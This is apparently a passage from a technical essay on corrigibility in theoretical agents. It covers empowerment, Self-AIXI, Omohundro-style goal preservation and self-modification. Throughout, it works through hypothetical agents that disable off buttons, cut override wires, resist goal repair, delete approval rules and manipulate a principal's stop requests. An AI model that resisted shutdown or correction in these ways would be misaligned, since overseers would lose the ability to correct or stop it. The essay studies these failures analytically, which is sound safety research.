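Empowerment maximisation and curiosity-driven exploration can lead to different behaviour, although Hayashi and Takahashi write of them as if they were the same thing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, for example, gives an agent an internal reward that falls when it can fully predict its surroundings or when they are hopelessly random. In a room with three switches that reliably control three lamps, such an agent loses interest once it knows which switch controls which lamp, but an empowerment-driven agent still has 3 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment is not designed for exploration, and that an agent with plenty of control is satisfied even if it knows little about the rest of the world. A purely curious agent therefore has nothing to lose from shutdown once it has nothing left to learn, whereas an empowerment-driven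 agent's potential loss does not shrink as it learns about the room.

Turner's measure of power averages attainable value over many goals, so it depends on which goals are included. With random rewards, the off state had a power of 1/2, but Turner and colleagues point out that it has the maximum power if the only goal included is to be off. The empowerment of the off state is zero in both cases, because empowerment doesn't depend on goals.

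This independence from goals also has a drawback, because empowerment can be higher when a person can reach none of their goals than when they can reach all of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two settings for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches at each step, or none, but cannot reach any of the goals. In the second, the switches are frozen and the person can reach every goal. Empowerment, calculated by counting every distinguishable path through the three steps, is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits in the first setting and only 3.70 bits in the second.

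Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a human whom a robot assists, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent's own empowerment. The agent may prefer a panel of useless switches to the means of achieving anything. A principal could perhaps keep it harmlessly occupied with such switches, but it would still have more to lose from shutdown than it would without them.

Unlike empowerment, reward has no natural zero. Subtracting 2 from every reward made the reward-driven agent prefer shutdown. The same change cannot work for empowerment, because mutual information cannot be negative, so no state can have less empowerment than shutdown. An agent also has zero empowerment if it cannot sense anything or if its human overrides every move. A designer could set an agent's reward at each step to its empowerment minus 3 bits, and in the open field it would then prefer shutdown. But that agent would be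 maximising a reward the designer had chosen, with empowerment as only one part of it.

Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and say that the drive makes the agent naturally averse to it. Hayashi and Takahashi likewise argue that an agent may seek power as a direct result of this drive, not only to secure future reward. The grid supports these claims insofar as the agent has a reason to disable the override even without any further goal. The agent must still foresee the override and be able to disable it.

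### Horizons, pauses and helpers

The agent can foresee only as far as its horizon, the number of steps over which it calculates its empowerment. Suppose it picks each action by calculating its empowerment over the next five steps, and the principal will press the off button twenty steps from now. The press does not yet affect the calculation. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the button, it will detect the press too late to prevent it.

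The same risk of shutdown reduces an agent's empowerment more when its horizon is longer. An agent in an open field can reach 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A 20 per cent risk of shutdown before its first move reduces this by 1.19 bits, compared with 0.46 bits at a horizon of one step. With a very long horizon, an agent in a maze of 100 cells can reach every cell from any other, so its empowerment is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. It still has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would reduce its empowerment from 6.64 bits to zero.

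They mention a similar effect for an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of moves then leaves a different record, so five possible moves at each of five steps give $5\log_2 5 = 11.6$ bits wherever the agent is in the world. An agent able to alter its own sensors could reach this maximum by keeping a diary. If the diary records the moves it chose rather than the moves it made, an override no longer reduces its empowerment. Shutdown still does, because the agent can't write in the diary while it is off.

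An agent loses less empowerment from being switched off if it expects somebody to switch it on again. If it looks one step ahead, it cannot tell a pause from a permanent shutdown, since its empowerment at the next step is zero in both cases. If it looks five steps ahead and will be off for two of them, it has three moves left and can reach 25 cells. The pause lowers its empowerment from 5.93 to 4.64 bits. It would accept such a pause if it gained more than 1.29 bits in return, for example from better sensors or a new arm. A principal who always restarts the agent promptly, with its abilities intact or improved, should meet less resistance than one who might not. Promising a restart doesn't help when the principal wants to stop the agent for good, which is the case that matters most.

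Humans can also widen an agent's options. Suppose the agent is stuck in a corner with 1.58 bits of empowerment, and a human offers to lead it into the open if it leaves in place a visible override with a 20 per cent probability. Accepting gives the agent 1.86 bits, so it accepts, as it would for any override probability up to about 32 per cent. Once it is in the open and no longer needs the human, it can get 2.32 bits by disabling the override. The agent cooperates only as long as the human can withdraw something it cannot get for itself. A self-improving agent is likely to need less and less from people, so this dependence is a poor basis for lasting control.

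According to Salge and colleagues, Philippe Capdepuy found that when several agents in a shared world each maximise their own empowerment, the result depends heavily on the setting. Sometimes one agent can gain only at another's expense, and sometimes all of them end up with high empowerment. In one of his simulations, agents that sensed only the density of their neighbours formed clusters, because empty space gave them nothing to influence. An empowerment-driven agent might likewise value having people around because they respond to it, but it would have no particular reason to value their ability to correct it.

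### Influence in the other direction

A principal who corrects an agent by giving it instructions needs the agent's behaviour to depend on what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this dependence plasticity. They measure it with directed information, a variant of mutual information that counts only influence running forwards in time:

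$$I(O_{1:n}\to A_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the observations $O$ so far reveal about the action $A_i$ beyond what the earlier actions reveal. Each observation $O_i$ comes before the action $A_i$. An agent's plasticity is the largest value of this sum over a chosen set of environments. An agent that always does the same thing, or follows a fixed timetable, has zero plasticity.

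Empowerment is plasticity with actions and observations exchanged. Abel and colleagues therefore prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In two-player poker, for example, each player's actions are the other's observations, so one player's empowerment is the other's plasticity. An agent's principal is part of its environment, so if observations have no effect on the agent, the principal cannot influence it through signals.

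They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity compete. Over the same stretch of time, the sum of the two cannot exceed the information that the actions or the observations can carry, whichever is less. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever has no effect and a coin toss sets the light. The mouse's control increases from room to room until, at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse with full control can learn nothing about the coin from the light, because the light shows only what the mouse has done.

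The theorem still allows a powerful agent to respond to its principal. It applies to the influence an agent exerts, while empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it measures the influence an agent could exert. An agent can therefore have a great deal of unused influence and still respond to everything its principal says. The theorem also compares influence in the two directions over the same pair of time intervals, so an agent can listen first and act afterwards. Finally, a command to stop requires very little capacity. A hundred choices among five moves can carry up to 232 bits, and a yes-or-no signal uses at most one of them.

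An agent can also have plasticity without being obedient. One that runs away whenever it hears the word "stop" is responding to its observations, and so is one that studies its principal in order to outwit them. The measure can understate responsiveness too. Abel and colleagues note that an agent has zero plasticity in any fully deterministic environment, because its observations could not have turned out differently. By this measure, a principal who always says "stop" after the tenth step has no influence, even if the agent stops every time because of the command.

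The trade-off is, however, relevant to manipulation. If an agent gains so much influence over its principal that it can determine whether they ask it to stop, it is in the same position as the mouse with full control of the light. The agent learns from the request only what it has itself brought about, and the principal can no longer use the request to correct the agent.

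## Self-AIXI and the claim that universal AI maximises empowerment

A designer can make a reward maximiser prefer shutdown by lowering its rewards, but this cannot work on an agent driven by empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi claim that an ideal reward maximiser also maximises empowerment. If so, AIXI would have a second reason to resist shutdown, and adjusting its rewards might not be enough. Their argument is based on Self-AIXI, so it depends on how that agent learns and whether it ends up behaving like AIXI.

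### An agent that predicts itself

To value a single action, AIXI has to plan all its later actions as well. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 to replace this planning with prediction. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies:

$$\zeta(a\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

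The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})$ is the probability that the agent gives to the hypothesis that it is following policy $\pi$. After each action, the agent multiplies every policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It learns about itself from its actions in the same way as it learns about the world from its observations. Its rule for acting is

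$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

so it takes the action with the highest expected value if it afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's rule has $Q^*_\xi$ in the same place, which assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards.

Suppose the agent plays rounds of two steps and knows the rules. At the first step it can either take a coin worth 0.6 or walk to another room. If it takes the coin, nothing happens at the second step. If it walks to the room, it can open a box there for a reward of 1 or leave it shut for no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the room and opening the box is worth 0.9, so AIXI does that.

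Self-AIXI starts with equal weight on two policies it might follow in the second room, always opening the box and opening it one time in ten. Its choices at the first step give no evidence about which is right. It therefore expects to open the box with probability 0.55, values the walk at about 0.50, and takes the coin. If somebody carries it into the second room, it opens the box regardless of its prediction, because opening is worth more than leaving it shut. The weight of the second policy then falls by a factor of ten relative to the first, and the predicted probability of opening rises to 0.92. This raises the value of the walk to 0.83, so the agent walks to the box from the next round on.

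The improvement works in general because the best action is worth at least as much as the average over the actions that $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore does a little better at each step than it predicted, and it uses Bayes' rule to include the improvement in its next prediction. Catt and colleagues compare this to the game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero, which search for a good move and then train a network to predict the result of the search. They also tested rough approximations of both ideal agents, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

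### Actions as evidence

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out an inconsistency in the 2023 paper's definition of $Q^\zeta_\xi$. One formula averages over policies with the weights from before the action, but the rest of the paper seems to require that the agent first update the weights on the action it is considering.

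This difference can decide whether the agent disables its off button. Suppose the principal will press the button after two more steps, and the agent that earns 1 per step now needs two unrewarded steps to disable it, one to remove a cover and one to cut a wire. Working until the press is worth 1.9, disabling the button is worth 8.1, and removing the cover but then going back to work is worth 0.9. Suppose also that Self-AIXI gives a weight of 0.9 to a policy that never interferes with the button, and 0.1 to one that removes the cover and cuts the wire whenever there is time for both.

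With the old weights, removing the cover is worth $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times8.1=1.62$, so the agent keeps working. With the updated weights, it is worth 8.1, so the agent removes the cover. The value is higher because only the second policy ever removes the cover, so an agent that has done so can be sure that it will cut the wire. Wyeth and colleagues call an agent that uses the old weights a one-step causal decision theorist and one that uses the updated weights an evidential decision theorist, which judges an action partly by what the action would reveal about the agent. They think Catt and colleagues probably intended the updated weights. Hayashi and Takahashi copy the formula with the old weights.

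### Does Self-AIXI become AIXI?

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's goes to zero under two assumptions. The proof has three steps. First, if the policy Self-AIXI actually follows is among its candidates, $\zeta$ comes to predict its actions correctly. Second, once it does, no single action improves much on the predicted policy. Third, a policy that no single action can improve much is close to optimal. The first step needs one of the assumptions, and the third needs the other.

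The first assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the agent's hypotheses include the truth with positive probability. For Self-AIXI this is circular, because the set of candidate policies has to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on a mixture over the whole set. The set of all computable policies doesn't contain it, because Self-AIXI is uncomputable when its mixtures are broad enough to be universal. Catt and colleagues left the search for a suitable set to future work.

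Wyeth and colleagues found one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself uses the oracle. A program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, and then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, for which the definition allows either answer.

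Wyeth and colleagues consider all policies that a program can compute with access to such an oracle. They prove that this set contains a suitable mixture $\zeta$ and a Self-AIXI policy based on it, as long as Self-AIXI may choose at random between equally good actions. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can get ever closer to their answers without being able to compute how close it is. This is still far from a real machine. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a related version of AIXI has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

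The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. In the form the proof uses, it limits how much further the predicted policy can fall short of the optimum after one of these actions than after the action the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent larger.

The agent with the coin and the box violates this condition. If it has taken the coin many times, it expects to keep taking it. After it takes the coin, its predicted future is then worth 1.42 less than the best possible future. After it walks to the box, the gap is 1.87, which is 32 per cent larger. The agent takes the coin forever unless somebody carries it into the second room again, because it predicts that it would act poorly there and so doesn't go there to test the prediction.

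Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues do not address the condition in their repair, and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* then proved that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, even with a grain of truth. In its counterexample, an agent can go up or down, and its prior makes it nearly certain that it always goes up. Even after a run of downward steps, it expects to go back up, so it never completes a descent that would have brought more reward, and every step up confirms its expectation. The theorem also covers agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead. The counterexample depends on a contrived choice of the programming language in which the agent measures simplicity, but the environment is computable and the sets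 of hypotheses are the usual broad ones.

Kim and Lee solve the problem with a version of Self-AIXI that acts at random with some small probability $\tau$ at each step and otherwise follows the usual rule. With $\tau=0.01$, the agent in the example walks to the box by chance about once in 200 rounds, so it eventually learns that it opens the box. They prove that this agent's value ends up within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in its true environment. The proof still requires a grain of truth, but not the off-policy condition.

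The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. For AIQI, a similar agent that predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment, Kim and Lee's proof requires $\tau\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, where $\tau$ is the probability of a random step, $\varepsilon$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, at most one step in a thousand can be random. The proof for Self-AIXI is nearly the same. In one respect the result is stronger than convergence to AIXI, because no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee a margin below 1/4 in every computable environment. However, the agent never stops acting at random, so if a short sequence of actions that disables its off button remains available, it will eventually take those actions by accident.

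### From self-prediction to empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi make a five-step argument about variational empowerment and use the convergence result in the last step. Variational empowerment is a lower bound that an agent obtains, using a learned guess, on the information between its actions and outcomes.

1. They add a term to Self-AIXI's rule:
$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left[Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)-\lambda\,d_t(a)\right],\qquad d_t(a)=\ln\pi^*(a\mid h_{<t})-\ln\zeta(a\mid h_{<t}).$$
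Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Averaged over the actions of $\pi^*$, the difference $d_t(a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$, which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If $\pi^*$ is certain to take an action that $\zeta$ expects with probability 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits.

2. They write variational empowerment for a sequence $z$ of $k$ actions, with the history at the end of the sequence as the outcome:
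$$\mathcal{E}=\max_q\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(z\mid h_{<t+k})}{p(z\mid h_{<t})}\right].$$

3. They equate the true distribution of the actions given the outcome with the optimal policy, multiplying its probabilities over the $k$ steps. They equate the learned guess $q$ with the mixture policy $\zeta$ in the same way.

4. Variational empowerment then splits into two parts, a negative divergence and the mutual information:
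$$\mathcal{E}=\max_q\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\right]+I(z;h_{<t+k}).$$

5. As Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, they argue, the divergence goes to zero. The first part thus reaches its highest possible value, and they conclude that variational empowerment is at its maximum.

Turner and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues had traced power-seeking to the pursuit of reward, which makes it instrumental. Hayashi and Takahashi argue from their result that it can also be intrinsic, because a universal agent would seek control as a direct result of its drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both give the same short-term reward. An agent that cared only about that reward might be indifferent, but an empowerment-seeking one prefers the region with more control.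 They also find the expression from the second step, with its sign reversed, in the "free energy" that agents minimise according to active inference, a theory from neuroscience. They take this as a sign that the agent is curious.

### The added term

The objections from here on come from working through the paper's equations and not from a published critique, except where a source is named.

Hayashi and Takahashi's argument is about a modified version of Self-AIXI. They present their result as a new reading of an established term in Self-AIXI, but the rule that Catt and colleagues defined has no such term. They themselves say that setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers the original rule.

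The term also has the wrong sign. It is meant to move the agent towards the optimal policy, but with $\lambda$ positive, as in the main text, it pushes the agent away. Suppose $\pi^*$ takes the better of two actions with probability 0.9 and $\zeta$ gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the term subtracts 0.59 from the score of the better action and adds 1.61 to the score of the worse one. The appendix first repeats that $\lambda$ is positive and later describes it as negative. A negative $\lambda$ would correct the direction, but the paper also writes Self-AIXI's objective as a loss that contains $+\lambda D(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$, and minimising that loss favours a smaller divergence only if $\lambda$ is positive.

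If the optimal policy is deterministic, as AIXI's is apart from ties, the term is infinite for every action that $\pi^*$ never takes. Those actions get an infinite bonus if $\lambda$ is positive and an infinite penalty if it is negative. The term is finite for the optimal action, which contradicts the appendix's claim that in such cases the term may be the same for all actions and so drop out.

The agent also cannot calculate the term, because it depends on the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which the appendix describes as unknown. To find $\pi^*$, the agent would have to do AIXI's exhaustive planning, which Self-AIXI was designed to avoid, and it could then just follow the result. Designers could use the agent's current best guess instead, but the divergence would then measure whether two of the agent's own estimates agree, and they might agree even when both are wrong.

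### A better bound on the same information

Even without these problems, the fifth step wouldn't show that the agent gains control. In the fourth step's formula, only the divergence depends on $\zeta$. Reducing the divergence to zero raises variational empowerment until it equals the mutual information, but doesn't change the mutual information itself. If an agent has one switch that controls one lamp, better self-prediction can raise its variational empowerment to at most 1 bit. It could have 3 bits in a room with three switches and three lamps, but the limit result doesn't show that the agent would move there.

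Hayashi and Takahashi connect reward to empowerment by remarking that maximising reward often requires reaching states in which the agent can keep or expand its control. That may well be true, but it is again an instrumental reason to seek control, and the intrinsic drive was supposed to be additional to any such reason.

The fifth step also needs more than convergence of value. When two actions are equally good, $\pi^*$ may always take one and Self-AIXI the other, so that they earn the same reward but the divergence is infinite. And $\zeta$ approaches whatever policy the agent follows, which need not be optimal. For the agent that keeps taking the coin, the optimal policy is to walk to the box. When the probability $\zeta$ gives to walking to the box has fallen to one in a thousand, the divergence at the first step is about 10 bits and still growing.

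### What counts as the outcome

Hayashi and Takahashi say that the agent's actions influence the resulting state, but in their notation this state is the history, which records actions as well as observations and rewards. Since the history shows which actions the agent took, the mutual information equals the entropy of the actions. Its maximum is therefore the same in every situation, as it was for the agent that could sense all its past actions. This holds even in a permanent state of zero reward that represents being off, if the model still records the agent's useless actions there. An agent that maximised this quantity would have no reason to prefer one situation to another, or to avoid shutdown.

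The third step is inconsistent with this reading, because it replaces the certainty that comes from reading the history with the probability that the policy gave to each action beforehand. For a single action, this means that the outcome reveals nothing about what the agent did, so the mutual information is zero everywhere. For a longer sequence, the expression becomes

$$H(z\mid h_{<t})-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}H(a_{t+i}\mid h_{<t+i}),$$

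which measures how much the agent's later actions depend on what it has observed since the start of the sequence. Suppose a light turns red or green at random, and the agent then steps left on red and right on green, although its steps change nothing that it will ever see. Its empowerment is zero, but the expression gives 1 bit. This is the directed information from observations to actions that Abel and colleagues use to define plasticity. Taken literally, then, the term that Hayashi and Takahashi label empowerment measures influence in the opposite direction, from the environment to the agent.

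The outcome could instead be only what the agent observes after acting, as in the usual definition of empowerment. The mutual information then does measure control, but the third step fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent sets a switch on or off with equal probability and a lamp shows the switch's position. Someone who sees the lamp knows the position for certain, but the agent's policy still gives each position a probability of one half. If $\zeta$ matches the policy perfectly and serves as the guess, the bound is 0 bits, though the true information is 1 bit. Perfect self-prediction therefore doesn't make the bound tight, because a good guess has to account for how the environment responds, and a policy contains no information about that.

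### Reward without control

A small example shows that no repair of the proof could establish the claim for all environments and rewards. Suppose the agent on the grid can settle in an open cell, with 2.32 bits of empowerment, or in a corner, with 1.58. The open cell gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the corner gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 5 for staying in the open cell and 10 for staying in the corner. Once AIXI has learned this, it stays in the corner, while an agent driven by empowerment moves to the open cell.

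A weaker claim, that reward maximisation tends to increase empowerment, could still be true for many kinds of reward. Showing this would require an argument about which rewards are likely, similar to the one Turner and colleagues make for their own measure of power.

The choice between two regions with the same short-term reward doesn't help the argument either. AIXI also counts later rewards, so if the region with more control leads to more later reward, AIXI goes there for instrumental reasons. If the two regions are worth the same in total, it is indifferent. Hayashi and Takahashi also write that designers can tune or gradually reduce the weight of the empowerment term so that external reward eventually dominates. That would preserve AIXI's performance, but the intrinsic drive would fade as the agent approaches AIXI.

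### What is left for corrigibility

The instrumental case for resisting shutdown doesn't rely on the link to empowerment. If the link had held, AIXI would also have had a drive for empowerment that survives a change of reward, which would have limited what a designer could do about the resistance. No such drive has been proven. An AIXI that expects only negative rewards prefers to be off, even though its empowerment would then be zero.

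The concern does apply to agents deliberately given an empowerment bonus. Hayashi and Takahashi recommend such a bonus because a practical learner, unlike AIXI, needs something to make it explore. Suppose the agent with the off button works in an open cell. If a designer adds 0.1 to its reward per bit of empowerment, its future is worth about 12.3 instead of 10, so it has more to lose from shutdown for a reason unrelated to its task.

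Self-AIXI's model of itself might also be useful to a principal. Catt and colleagues argue that keeping beliefs about the world separate from beliefs about the agent's own policy makes the agent easier to interpret and verify, though they add that this advantage disappears if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one. A principal could look up the probability that $\zeta$ assigns to cutting the wire. That number could be badly misleading on its own, because $\zeta$ describes what the agent expects itself to do, and the agent then takes whichever action looks best. The agent with the box expected to open it with probability 0.55 but was certain to do so. If someone has already removed the cover from the off button, Self-AIXI cuts the wire even if $\zeta$ gives this a probability of only 0.1. The principal would need to check the action values as well.

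The agent that used the old weights left its button alone because it gave itself a low chance of finishing the job. This restraint is fragile. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the button alone was worth 0.19 and disabling it was worth 0.81, a difference of 0.62. If a version of the agent that explores at random satisfies Kim and Lee's assumptions and has a margin of 0.1, it cannot keep accepting a loss of 0.62 once it has learned enough.

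## Whether corrigibility survives self-improvement

Self-AIXI lost its restraint towards its off button as it learned, although its goal stayed the same. An agent that can rewrite its own code might also change its goal, delete a safety rule or build a successor without one. According to a well-known argument, such an agent would at least keep its goal.

### The case for goal preservation

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system tends to preserve its goal. The argument has four premises:

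1. The agent chooses its actions by how well they serve its present goal.
2. Any later version of the agent will pursue whatever goal it then has.
3. A version with a different goal would serve the present goal less well.
4. The agent foresees this and can prevent the change.

The third premise has exceptions. If a principal switches off every agent that keeps the old goal but lets altered agents continue some of the old work, an agent with the old goal has a reason to accept the alteration.

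Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed to preserve its goals. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and runs a search for proofs alongside it. In *The New AI*, the axioms for these proofs describe the utility function, the cost and effect of every hardware instruction, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial software. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not install a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards, because it would first have to prove that doing so was useful by its present utility function.

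A Gödel machine's utility function is typically the reward it expects over its remaining lifetime. If it were the agent with the off button, it would therefore rewrite itself to disable the button once it had proved that doing so would increase that expected reward.

### Three ways to value an edit

Everitt and colleagues work out when the argument holds. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they use to judge the future and in the policy they expect to follow.

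The chess agent can use a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the original function gives 0.5 per step for good play and 0.1 for careless play, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent makes the swap, it still plays its current move well, but it plays carelessly afterwards because every move scores 1 under the new function.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. If, for example, it values keeping its current goal at 5 and swapping it at 10, it makes the swap. Everitt and colleagues prove that always making this swap is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation. In the worst case, the altered agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether it is shut down.

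An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, whatever edits it makes. It values both options at 5, so it is indifferent and may make the swap by accident. It can also damage itself for a small gain. Suppose a rover can earn 1 at this step by driving over rocks that will wreck its computer, or 0.9 by driving around them, and that a working rover earns 1 at every later step. An ignorant rover values the two routes at 10 and 9.9, so it drives over the rocks, even though that route is really worth only 1 because a wrecked rover earns nothing later.

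A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects each later action to come from the policy it will have by then. It values the swap at $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$ and keeps its goal. A rover of this kind would drive around the rocks.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | 5 | 10 |
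| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 5 | 1.4 |

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original goal, whatever the agent observes. A worse policy would lower the value of the action that installs it, so an optimal agent would not take that action. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that some optimal policy never edits itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

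"Harmless" here means that the agent loses nothing as judged by its original goal, which Everitt and colleagues assume is the right one. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will edit it, and their theorem does not cover tampering with the agent's inputs. For example, a realistic chess agent keeps its goal of winning rewards but could still alter the program that reports its wins.

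AIXI seems to be an ignorant agent, because it expects to choose every later action by its present rule. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assume that actions never affect the agent itself. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour, so it could in principle learn that it acts worse after certain edits.

### What goal preservation protects

A realistic agent judges edits to itself by its present goal, so if that goal is corrigible, it has a reason to stay corrigible. Suppose an edit would raise its output from 1 to 1.2 per step but make later versions ignore the off button, and under its present goal this loss of control is worth −0.5 per step. The edited agent would score only 0.7 per step by that goal, compared with 1 without the edit, so the agent rejects the edit.

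For the same reason, an agent protects a goal that its designers got wrong. If they try to repair the chess agent's utility function, and the repaired agent would earn only 0.2 per step under the old function, accepting the repair is worth 2. Using one unrewarded step to prevent the repair is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence and list corrigibility first among the problems that realistic agents still have.

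Much therefore depends on whether the first version's goal includes accepting changes to that goal. If it does, the principal can repair other mistakes later. A mistake in the part about accepting changes is more dangerous. Suppose the designers wrote "obey whoever enters the password" when they meant "obey the operator". The operator can correct this as long as the password works. But if a thief enters the password first and changes it, the agent will preserve its obedience to the thief.

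Goal preservation can also stop an agent from learning people's values. A realistic agent that learns these values by changing its utility function will want to modify itself to stop learning, because its future self would otherwise pursue different goals. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem because its goal is always to maximize the human's utility, and only its beliefs about that utility change.

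Self-improvement also puts exploration at risk, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Kim and Lee made their version of Self-AIXI act at random now and then, which guaranteed that it would learn. If the agent with the off button acts at random on one step in a hundred and earns nothing on those steps, its future is worth 9.9 instead of 10. A realistic agent that saw no further benefit in these steps would remove them, and would then no longer be guaranteed to learn.

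### When corrigibility costs performance

Designers might add corrigibility as a separate rule and leave the goal unchanged. Suppose the agent with the off button has to stop at every tenth step to wait for approval, and gets no reward at that step. Its future is then worth about 9.4. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an edit takes no time, so a realistic agent deletes the rule and gets 10. If deleting the rule took one unrewarded step, the agent would get only 9 and would keep the rule. The rule survives in that case only because removing it loses more reward than following it, and a self-improving agent is likely to find ways of editing itself that lose less.

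A rule that does not lower a policy's value is not secure either, because the theorem allows a realistic agent to choose any of the policies that are equal in value. If the agent's response to a press of the button does not affect that value, a new policy may respond differently.

Self-editing can also damage an agent's ability to learn from correction, even if the agent accepts correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that edit the family of rules they can learn. They measure a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. In their main example, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and can edit itself to use higher-degree polynomials. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten points, even random ones, so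 a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that the agent will classify the next one correctly.

Each increase in the degree may improve the fit to the data at hand, so an agent that maximises its immediate utility has a reason to keep increasing it. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility–learning tension. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from finite data if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has bounded capacity.

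One proposed safeguard lets the agent make an edit only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and the new rules stay within a family whose capacity the designers limited in advance. With high probability, each edit then lowers the true error rate by at least some amount $\tau$. If the error rate starts at 0.30, the best achievable rate is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the agent can make at most ten edits.

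The agent may gain by weakening the gates, so the designers have to protect them too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying the same capacity test to every edit of them. They do not claim to have solved the regress in which each safeguard needs another to protect it. The same regress arises for any rule that protects an off switch.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human feedback, which it treats as one more learning signal. It argues that feedback becomes "toothless" if self-improvement makes an agent resistant to later updates. This is possible, but the theorem does not show that it will happen. Wang and colleagues assume independent examples from a fixed source and report no experiments. They also note that modern neural networks often learn much better than worst-case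 theory predicts. An agent with unlimited capacity loses the guarantee but may still learn from its principal.

### Trusting a successor

The 2015 desiderata require an agent's successors to obey shutdown commands. This seems harder to ensure than the other requirements, because designers can examine the agent they have built but not the agents it will build later. Small risks also accumulate over generations. If each generation passes on its corrigibility with probability 0.99, and no generation recovers it once lost, the chance that it survives 50 generations is about 60 per cent.

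An agent might demand a proof that its successor is safe. This is feasible for a limited change, such as a faster sorting routine that always gives the same output as the old one. It is much harder if the successor will act on its own proofs, because to approve such a successor in general, the agent would have to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent would have to prove its own reasoning sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. This problem is known as the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. A successor with stronger axioms is even harder to approve, because it can prove things that the agent cannot.

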